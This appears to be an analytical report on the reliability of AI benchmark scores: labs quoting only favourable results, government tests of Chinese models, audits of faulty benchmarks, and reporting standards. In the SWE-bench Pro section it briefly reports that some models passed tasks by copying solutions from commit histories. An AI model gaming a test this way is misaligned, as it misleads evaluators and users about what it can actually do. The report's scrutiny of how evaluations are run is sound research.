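The definition of "reported" is a bigger problem, because a benchmark counts if any one of eight labs has ever published a score on it. Suppose OpenAI publishes a good score on test A and leaves out a bad one on test B, while Anthropic publishes B and leaves out A. Both tests count as reported, so the analysis would miss both omissions. This definition is reasonable for checking whether labs as a group train for well-known benchmarks, but it works poorly for catching one company that leaves out its bad results.

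Google DeepMind, one of the eight labs, funded the study, and two DeepMind researchers are co-authors. The code and list of benchmarks are public, though, so anyone can repeat the analysis with a stricter definition.

### Government tests of Chinese models

A stricter approach compares one model's results on the tests its developer chose with its results on other tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did roughly this for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. According to DeepSeek's own results, V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI's tests put it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

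CAISI first reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA Diamond score for V4 to make sure it was running the model properly. It then tested V4 on nine benchmarks in five subjects.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | V4's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 79% | 74% | −5 |
| FrontierScience | Science problems | 72% | 74% | +2 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 91% | 90% | −1 |
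| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Maths | 92% | 97% | +5 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Maths | 95% | 96% | +1 |
| SMT 2025 | Maths | 94% | 96% | +2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 46% | 32% | −14 |
| PortBench | Rewriting tools in another programming language | 60% | 44% | −16 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 63% | 46% | −17 |

On the first six tests, V4 is level with Opus 4.6 or slightly ahead on average. On the last three, none of which DeepSeek included in its report, V4 trails by 14 to 17 points. CAISI ran all nine tests itself, so exaggerated scores from DeepSeek can't explain the difference.

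Training on public test questions could explain the gap, because PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set are both private. But V4 did about as badly on the hacking challenges, which CAISI took from a university's training platform. The maths tests are also close to saturated, so they couldn't show a gap even if V4 were weaker at maths. V4 may simply be worse at long agentic tasks and unfamiliar puzzles than at exam questions.

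The eight-month figure also depends on how CAISI combined the results. It used a method similar to Epoch AI's index and gave the five subjects equal weight. Hacking and abstract reasoning have only one test each, so the three tests on which V4 did badly carry half the weight despite being a third of the tests. On CAISI's scale, V4 scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, which CAISI says gives Opus three times the odds of solving a given task. Weighting each test equally would probably have narrowed the gap.

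CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, and its announcement about earlier DeepSeek models stressed that they lagged behind American models and posed risks to national security. It therefore has some interest in finding a gap. It did commit to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, which is a good safeguard, and it reported that V4 was cheaper than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks. But its chart comparing its own findings with DeepSeek's includes only benchmarks on which V4 lags, so a reader who looks only at the chart would miss the tests on which V4 kept up.

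In late 2025, CAISI (2025) found a similar profile in Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Willison (2026) recorded that Moonshot had announced state-of-the-art results on Humanity's Last Exam and the web research test BrowseComp. In CAISI's tests, Kimi scored 83.8% on GPQA, between GPT-5 (86.9%) and Claude Opus 4 (78.8%). It trailed both on SWE-bench Verified, with 56.2% against GPT-5's 63.0% and Opus 4's 66.7%, and on the hacking test Cybench, with 40.0% against 73.5% and 46.9%. These results suggest that Kimi's lead on the tests Moonshot advertised didn't extend to software and security work. They don't contradict Moonshot's claims, because CAISI didn't run those two tests.

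The contrast was sharper for Moonshot's next big release, Kimi K3, in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding, the building of the visible part of websites and apps. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3 a score of 57 on its general index, close behind Fable 5 at 60 and Sol at 59.

A week after Kimi K3's release, the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI published a joint study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On ExploitBench, K3 did not gain full control of the target software in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models did in about 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

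The study covers only hacking, and the evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers couldn't have got the same performance from them. K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, an impressive result for an open model. The study doesn't refute the coding scores, but it gives good reason to doubt that America's overall lead had disappeared.

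### Coding tests with private code and human reviewers

PortBench is one way to test coding on problems that models can't have seen. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes another, which uses private code licensed from companies. In one task, the agent has to fix a billing service that has stopped charging tax. Each business on the platform handles tax differently, some customers are exempt, and the agent has to work out the rules from the code and the connected services.

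Specific Labs tested eight models on ten tasks, with eight attempts at each task. It ran most of the models in their developers' own coding products. Five of the models also have a published score on DeepSWE, the public test on which the leading models had similar scores in September 2026.

| Model | DeepSWE, as developers reported it | Real-SWE |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 75.4% | 23.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 33.8% |
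| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.7% | 31.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7% | 16.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | 38.8% |

Fable 5.1 moves from last place to first, and Astra scores twice as high as Sol, although they were only 1.4 points apart on DeepSWE. This fits the suspicion that DeepSWE no longer distinguished good models from one another and so didn't show Astra's progress in coding.

However, ten tasks is a very small sample, and Fable's lead over Astra is only four successes out of 80 attempts. Repeating each task eight times reduces the luck within a task, but not the luck of which ten tasks are on the test. If all 80 attempts were independent, Fable's score would have a standard error of about 5 points. If a model either always solved a task or always failed it, there would effectively be only ten results, and the standard error would be about 15 points. The actual standard error is somewhere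 in between, so the order of the top few models could easily change with different tasks.

The low scores also don't prove that models had memorised the public tests, since the private tasks may just be harder. Specific Labs built its benchmark on licensed company code and has an interest in persuading people that public code isn't enough, but it has no obvious reason to prefer one developer's model over another's.

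A benchmark can also be too lenient about what counts as a solution. SWE-bench Verified relies on automated tests, but in a real project, maintainers also decide whether to accept ("merge") each proposed change, called a pull request or PR. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

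The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR treats this as the best score anyone could expect and divides the models' merge rates by it. If a model passes the automated tests on 60% of tasks and the maintainers would merge its work on 24%, its adjusted merge rate is 24 / 0.68, or about 35%. The gap between its test score and its merge rate is then 25 points instead of 36.

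The adjusted merge rate averaged 24.2 points below the automated test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Either way, maintainers would have rejected roughly half or more of the patches that passed.

The reasons for rejection ranged from poor style to code that broke something else or didn't fix the problem at all. These problems affect comparisons between models as well as the level of their scores. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the automated tests on nearly the same number of tasks (61 and 63 of 95), but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

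METR does not claim that the models couldn't do better. Each agent had one attempt, while a human programmer would normally get comments and revise the patch. A prompt that explained the project's standards might have prevented many of the style problems. The adjustment is also uncertain, because the 68% is based on 47 human patches and has a standard error of almost 7 points. METR sells no coding product, though the finding fits its earlier result that AI tools slowed down experienced open-source developers.

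The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 24-point gap may not apply to models from late 2026. Some newer benchmarks use the stricter standard. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes FrontierCode 2.0 as a test of whether a maintainer would merge the agent's change.

### Why independent indices rank models differently

Two companies, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, each run many benchmarks themselves and combine the results into a single index. The weights below come from *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* (Artificial Analysis, index version 5.0.1) and *Vals Index* (Vals AI, 2026).

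| Subject | Artificial Analysis | Vals AI |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 25% | 37% |
| Science | 25% | – |
| Factual knowledge and hard exam questions | 25% | – |
| General office work | 25% | – |
| Finance | – | 52% |
| Legal work | – | 8% |
| Tax | – | 3% |

Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an index and gives tests within the same subject different weights. In coding, FrontierCode 2.0 counts for 15% of the index and Terminal-Bench 4.0 for 10%. The office work category is mostly AA-Briefcase, a private test of long business projects that counts for 15%. AutomationBench, which tests office workflows, counts for 5%, as does a test of reading long documents.

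Vals AI weights the subjects in proportion to their shares of the US economy, which range from about 8% of GDP for finance down to about 0.5% for tax. Each subject's score is the average of its tests. In late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 73.5% in finance, 78.2% in coding, 25.6% in legal work and 32.1% in tax. Its index was therefore

0.523 × 73.5 + 0.366 × 78.2 + 0.078 × 25.6 + 0.033 × 32.1 ≈ 70.1

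which was the highest of any model.

The two indices rank Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra in opposite orders. Astra leads by 57 to 50 on version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index, while Argon leads by 67.4% to 63.6% on the Vals Index. Astra is slightly better on Vals AI's coding tests, but Argon is about 5 points better in finance, 18 in legal work and 29 in tax. Legal work and tax make up only 11% of the Vals Index, but the differences there are large enough to account for more than half of Argon's lead. The Artificial Analysis index has no category for either subject, and half of it covers science and general knowledge, which the Vals Index leaves out.

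Artificial Analysis and Vals AI used different setups to run GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but got similar scores of 59% and 59.6%, close to OpenAI's own 57.9%. Their disagreement about which model is better overall therefore doesn't seem to come from bad measurement.

Weights can matter as much as the choice of tests. The Vals Index weights its four subjects by economic output. If they counted equally, Fable 5.2 would fall from first to eighth of the 15 models for which Vals AI lists detailed results, and Google's Gemini 4 models would take the first four places. Vals AI admits that its weighting is "a vast oversimplification". It weights coding by the output of the whole information sector, which also includes industries such as film and telecommunications. It weights finance by the output of the whole finance and insurance industry, although the tests cover only researching companies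 and building financial models.

Grading changes can move an index too. Vals AI's *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks* describes regrading a test of building web applications under a stricter rule that requires every step of a check to succeed. The company regraded existing applications, so the models' work hadn't changed. Fable 5.2's score fell from 93.8% to 83.5%, and Gemini 4 Neon's fell from 93.7% to 80.2%. The change to this one test lowered Fable's index by 1.3 points and Neon's by 1.6, enough to drop Neon from second place to third.

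An index can also change what it measures within months. In June 2026, OpenAI's test of professional work, GDPval, had the largest weight in the Artificial Analysis index, at 20% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By November, Artificial Analysis had removed five tests, including GDPval, that together had made up 54% of the index. Astra had done worse than Sol on GDPval, so removing GDPval helps explain why Astra's lead over Sol on the index grew so much that autumn. For this reason, Raschka (2026) keeps scores from different versions separate in *AA Intelligence Index*.

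When Artificial Analysis raised the share of private test material in its index to 40% in September, it said it wanted to make the index harder to game. By version 5.0.1, tests it labels private made up half of the total. Private tests are harder for developers to train on, but readers can't inspect the questions, so they have to trust the evaluator more.

The evaluators also have commercial interests. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced its stake in Vals AI in *Investing in Vals*, and the newsletter article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* discloses that the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng has invested in Artificial Analysis. Both companies also gain publicity when developers quote them. In a talk transcribed in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* (2026), an Artificial Analysis co-founder says Nvidia, Anthropic and Google had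 cited its work in recent launches. An evaluator that depends on developers for early access and publicity has some reason to stay on good terms with them, though none of this shows a bias towards a particular model.

### Accurate scores and an unrepresentative picture

A developer can quote an outside evaluator as selectively as its own tests. In late November 2026, three companies could each have truthfully claimed first place on an index from Vals AI. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led the main index, Google's Gemini 4 Neon led the finance and legal indices, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the science index.

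If OpenAI had quoted only the science result, every number would have been correct and independently measured, but readers would not have learned that GPT-6.2 Astra was eighth on the main index, or that it scored 24.3% on the tax test, less than half of Neon's 54.9%. Those omissions might not matter to a scientist, but they would have badly misled an accountant choosing a model.

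## Audits of popular benchmarks and of developers' reports

An outside evaluator who reruns a benchmark normally uses the same questions and answer key as the developer, so errors in the key affect both scores in the same way. Several groups have therefore checked the benchmarks themselves, and others have checked how much developers disclose about their testing.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

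SWE-bench dates from 2023 and draws its bug reports from 12 public Python projects. The model doesn't see the tests that will grade its work, and some of those tests check for behavior the bug report doesn't describe. OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. OpenAI presented these 500 as a more reliable test in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024).

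Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the test were responsible, OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

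Most of the faults were of two kinds. In 35.5% of the problems examined, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions that differed in some detail from the original programmer's. In one task, the tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the bug report, so a model that fixes the bug but names the function something else fails. In 18.8% of the problems, the tests were too wide and checked for features the task didn't ask for. One task comes from a code change that fixed three bugs in a maths library. The model gets a description of only one bug, but the tests check all three.

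The 59.4% error rate applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI audited. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362, where the likelier fault is tests that accept bad solutions. That fault may also be common, since project maintainers told METR that they would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

Models do solve some of the 82 faulty problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its score. The faulty problems would explain the slowdown well if no model could solve them, because the highest possible score would then be 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best result at the time.

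OpenAI's explanation is contamination. In one of those 31 tasks, the tests require a parameter that the bug report doesn't clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's private reasoning includes the detail that Django added this parameter in about version 4.1. An experienced Django programmer might remember that too, so the example is debatable. OpenAI has stronger evidence from a test in which GPT-5 questioned three models about every problem for up to 15 turns, trying to elicit details it hadn't supplied. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one problem's description and fix from the task's ID alone, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment in the original code word for word. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 problems each model had memorized, so nobody can tell how many points contamination added.

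The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may have a strategic motive for retiring the benchmark, since a contaminated test can make rivals look better, especially open models. That may be so, but some of the evidence came from OpenAI's own models, and the faulty tests are public, so anyone can inspect them.

### SWE-bench Pro and the second retraction

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from the data company Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks in several programming languages. The Center for AI Safety moved its public dashboard to the same test, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains.

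An objection to OpenAI's recommendation appeared on the forum LessWrong the next day, in a post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*. Someone in that discussion who had audited the whole benchmark estimated that 15% to 24% of its tasks were unsolvable. They had reported the problem to the benchmark's makers but received no reply.

OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

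This audit relied much more on AI than the February one. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts at each task, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In the first, AI agents with access to the project's code investigated each task, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers judged each task and found 249 broken (34.1%).

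Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number could be higher. But the engineers knew that every task they reviewed had already been flagged, which may have made them quicker to find fault.

OpenAI also found tests that were too lenient, letting incomplete solutions pass, and instructions that pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. The lenient tests help explain how a model could score 80.3% on a benchmark in which 30% of the tasks are broken. If 200 tasks are broken, 531 are sound. A score of 80.3% means 587 passes, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. The agents counted only about 30 tasks whose main flaw was lenient tests, so the model passed at least 26 tasks despite tests that were too strict or instructions that were incomplete or misleading. It may have guessed well from the surrounding code or remembered the original solution.

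The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test from its rankings because some models passed by copying solutions from the projects' commit histories (the records of past code changes).

The retraction came in the same week as the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. By August a Claude model led Sol on SWE-bench Pro, so OpenAI gave up little by abandoning the benchmark. Still, OpenAI's figure is probably about right whatever its motives, because the LessWrong estimate is not much lower and covers only unsolvable tasks.

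### Wrong answers in two expert exams

Exams are simpler to grade than coding tests, but their answer keys can be wrong. In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, published a check of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of about 2,500 questions. It had noticed errors when it tried its agents on the chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how FutureHouse then used a literature agent and independent experts to compare 321 official answers with published research.

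*About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that 29 ± 3.7% of the answers directly conflicted with peer-reviewed evidence. Research supported about half of the answers, and the remaining fifth or so depended on interpretation. A conflict with the literature doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, since papers can be wrong too. FutureHouse also had some stake in the finding, because errors in the answer key would excuse its own agents' mistakes.

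The way the exam was built makes a high error rate plausible. Its makers wanted questions that leading models got wrong. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong answer key, and models can answer 80% of the sound ones. Removing the questions that models get right eliminates those 80%, but keeps nearly all the questions with a wrong key, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. Of every 100 submissions, 19 sound questions and about 5 faulty ones remain, so the error rate rises from 5% to about 21%.

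FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions, but developers kept using the exam. OpenAI included it in the results table for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

FrontierMath was built much more carefully, with expert mathematicians writing and vetting the problems, but its error rate was even higher. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives the final figure as 42%. In June, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12.

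The faults were nearly as common in Tier 4, the research-level part that OpenAI later put at the top of its GPT-6 Astra announcement, where they affected 19 of 50 problems. If all 19 caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a model that solved every problem would have scored 62% on the old version, and Astra could not have scored 98%.

Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, relays Epoch AI's observation that scores rose for all models while the ranking stayed similar. It also says that GPT-5.5 went from about 35% to 72.5% on Tier 4, and attributes most of the rise to the corrections. That is barely possible arithmetically. GPT-5.5's old score corresponds to 17 of the 48 private problems. If it had solved those 17 again and all 12 corrected problems, it would have scored 29 out of 41, or 71%. Something else probably changed between the two runs as well.

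Epoch AI wrote in its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), that the benchmark's new version "shows a significant increase in AI math capabilities". Some of that increase reflects ability the models already had, which the old answer key had hidden.

The error rates for these four tests aren't comparable as they stand, because the auditors looked at different parts of each test.

| Test | What the auditors examined | Faulty share of that part | Known faults as a share of the whole test |
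|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 problems that o3 often failed | 59% | 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro, public part | 286 tasks flagged by a filter | 70% to 87% | 27% to 34% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 321 chemistry and biology questions | 29% | 4% |
| FrontierMath | All 350 problems | 42% | 42% |

The low figure for Humanity's Last Exam mostly reflects how little of it FutureHouse checked.

### An automated audit of 168 benchmarks

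In May 2026 Wang and colleagues published a way to audit tests on a much larger scale. One AI agent collects a task's instructions, files and grading code. A second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, looks for faults in the instructions, the computing environment and the grading. It classes faults that make the task unsolvable as major, and those an expert could work around as minor.

They ran it on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged major faults in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. The rate of major faults was 13.2% for maths, 14.1% for coding and 20.6% for agentic and tool-use tests. The rate was higher for professional work (38.4%) and for medical and safety tests (about 42%), where grading tends to be more complicated.

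Agentic tests therefore seem somewhat less sound than coding tests, at least by this measure. Part of the reason is that an agentic test can have a faulty environment, while a question-and-answer test has no environment. For example, an agent may be told to inspect a project's history in a container that lacks the necessary program.

The AI auditor also makes mistakes. When people checked 56 of its major findings, they fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. An earlier version running on Claude Opus 4.6 missed 7 of the 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently fixed in their tasks. If those rates held everywhere, the false alarms and missed faults would roughly cancel out, and about a quarter of tasks would really be faulty. Both samples are small, though, and in the Terminal-Bench comparison the auditor could also read records of agents attempting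 the tasks. It checked most of the 34,285 tasks without such records. On eight benchmarks where the researchers tried both methods, the auditor without the records found only about half of the major faults that it found with them.

### When errors change the ranking

Whether faulty tasks matter for comparing models depends on whether some models pass them more often than others. A model's score can be written as

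score = (1 − f)a + fb

where f is the share of tasks that are faulty, a is the model's pass rate on the sound tasks and b is its pass rate on the faulty ones.

If no model can pass the faulty tasks, b is zero for every model. All scores then shrink in the same proportion, so the ranking stays correct apart from noise. With 16.4% of tasks faulty, as in SWE-bench Verified, a real lead of 5 points would appear as 4.2. The maximum score is lower, and the test separates models a little less well.

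Faulty tasks can change the order of two models if the models pass them at different rates. Suppose 30% of a benchmark's tasks are faulty and model A scores 4 points higher than model B on the sound ones. The sound tasks then put A 2.8 points ahead in the total score. If B's pass rate on the faulty tasks is 10 points higher than A's, B gains 3 points and finishes 0.2 points ahead.

Several things can make b differ between models. A model that has seen the original solution in training will know the function name that a narrow test requires. Lenient tests help a model that does only half the job. Strict tests can also fail a model for doing more than the prompt asked, which is how Anthropic explains Claude Fable 5.1's low score on DeepSWE. These differences are most likely to matter between models with close scores, where a point or two decides the ranking.

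A wrong answer key can also hurt the best models most, because weaker models wouldn't have found the right answer anyway. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two faulty problems that the organization fixed in January 2026. The first had a faulty grader, and regrading old answers gave credit to five versions of OpenAI's models. The second had an error in its problem statement, so Epoch AI reran it on every model that had scored above 10%, and only two of the same five solved it. GPT-5.2 Pro gained credit for both problems, worth about 4 percentage points on the 48-problem test, while no other company's model gained anything.

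Wang and colleagues tested the effect by removing the flagged tasks. Average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and some models changed rank. The rise alone proves little, because removing any set of tasks that models often fail will raise their scores. However, they tested whether failed attempts led the auditor to report extra faults, and concluded that they didn't. The new rankings also need some caution, because a Claude model chose which tasks to remove. If it tends to flag tasks that other Claude models also misread, the filtered ranking will slightly favour those models.

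### What developers' reports leave out

A score is hard to interpret if the developer doesn't say how it ran the test, even when the test itself is sound. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They point out that companies' safety policies, their voluntary commitments to the White House and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI rely heavily on tests of dangerous capabilities, yet there was no widely used standard for documenting these tests.

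The standard is a checklist of 28 items, developed with advice from 23 experts. A developer following it reports the number of questions, an example, the grading method, the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the score. The developer also states what result would prove its conclusion wrong, and whether it fixed that condition in advance. If a detail would help an attacker, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body instead.

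The standard covers only reporting, so a report can meet every item and still describe a bad test. It also doesn't cover the coding and agentic scores that companies advertise, though most of the items would apply to them just as well. Developers have more incentive to fix a weak setup on a coding test, where it makes the model look worse, than on a weapons test, where it makes the model look safer.

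*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the three researchers usually scored each evaluation separately, and all three settled disagreements together. They then sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

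Of the 23 items in their tally, 8 were met in full by at least one report, another 8 were met only in part, and 7 were not met by any. No report gave an example question, a full account of how the developer got the model's best performance, or concrete conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong. Individual evaluations met fewer items than the reports combined. The best-documented evaluation in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23 items at least partly, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

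One of their examples shows how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, so the new model seemed no better. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI couldn't have followed SecureBio's recommended method, which came out after the o3 report, but readers of that report had no warning that the easier format might be hiding an improvement.

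The Gemini report left out human scores. Reed and colleagues added them and found that Gemini beat experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the others. The experts had taken the harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favors Gemini.

All three reports came out before the standard did, so the companies weren't ignoring it. Reed and colleagues helped write the standard. They chose these reports partly because they were unusually detailed, so reporting elsewhere in the industry was probably worse in spring 2025. Practice may have improved since, but in September 2026 the Stanford researchers raised the same kind of problem when they complained about missing details in GPT-6 Astra's system card.

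### Proposed rules and what they would cost

A change log is the easiest remedy. Epoch AI's log for the old FrontierMath Tier 4 gives the date of each change, the reason for it and the models affected. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens because models kept running out, and reran a selection of recent strong models. Readers of the log can see that some older scores were obtained under a stricter token limit. If OpenAI had kept such a log for the Astra announcement, nobody would have needed archived copies to find out which scores had changed. The main drawback is some embarrassment. A log also doesn't update the old scores in other companies' announcements, so anyone comparing models still has to check which version each score came from.

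*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) calls for "no leaderboard without an audit trail". It recommends publishing each score with the results of any manual review, the hidden requirements in the tests, the checks for leaked answers and the remaining uncertainty. If part of the test is cleaner than the rest, it recommends a second score for that part. Ganhotra complains that OpenAI published its findings on the two SWE-bench tests without labelling each task as sound or broken. Without those labels, other developers can't calculate the second score.

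That complaint seems fair for the public tasks, and Wang and colleagues did release their labels. For private tests, explaining a fault in detail may give away the question. Audits are also a lot of work. OpenAI's two took at least 828 and 1,430 individual reviews by engineers. And an audit trail can give false confidence. SWE-bench Verified had an excellent one by the standards of 2024, with three engineers on every task, but it still contained at least 82 faulty problems. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends that benchmark makers prepare for contamination, analyse errors and use statistics to compare models. Having them do more of the work is more efficient than having every developer audit the same test.

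Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal tests. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported 73.1% on a test called "Expert-SWE (Internal)" but published nothing about what the tasks were or how it had vetted them. OpenAI could publish a short description and one example with little effort and without giving away much of the test.

Neither a change log nor an audit trail would stop a company from publishing only its best results. Listing every evaluation run would help, because readers could discount a score they knew was the best of six. But developers test unfinished models constantly, and a complete list would be enormous, full of failed runs and useful to competitors. A list limited to the released model would be more practical. It would show the selection of settings and tests, but not the choice between versions of the model before release. Outsiders would also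 have to trust that the list was complete, unless an auditor could compare it with the company's logs.

Choosing the tests in advance, as CAISI did before it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, deals with selection more directly. McCaslin and colleagues point to preregistration in the social sciences, where researchers publish their plan before they collect data. Preregistration would be harder for an AI developer because tests go out of date so quickly. A company that committed in March 2026 to reporting SWE-bench Pro would have had to publish its score in July, just as OpenAI was calling the test broken. The company could reasonably drop the test if it said so and explained why. The timing of the commitment matters more, because a company that has already tried the tests in private can promise to report the ones it expects to win.
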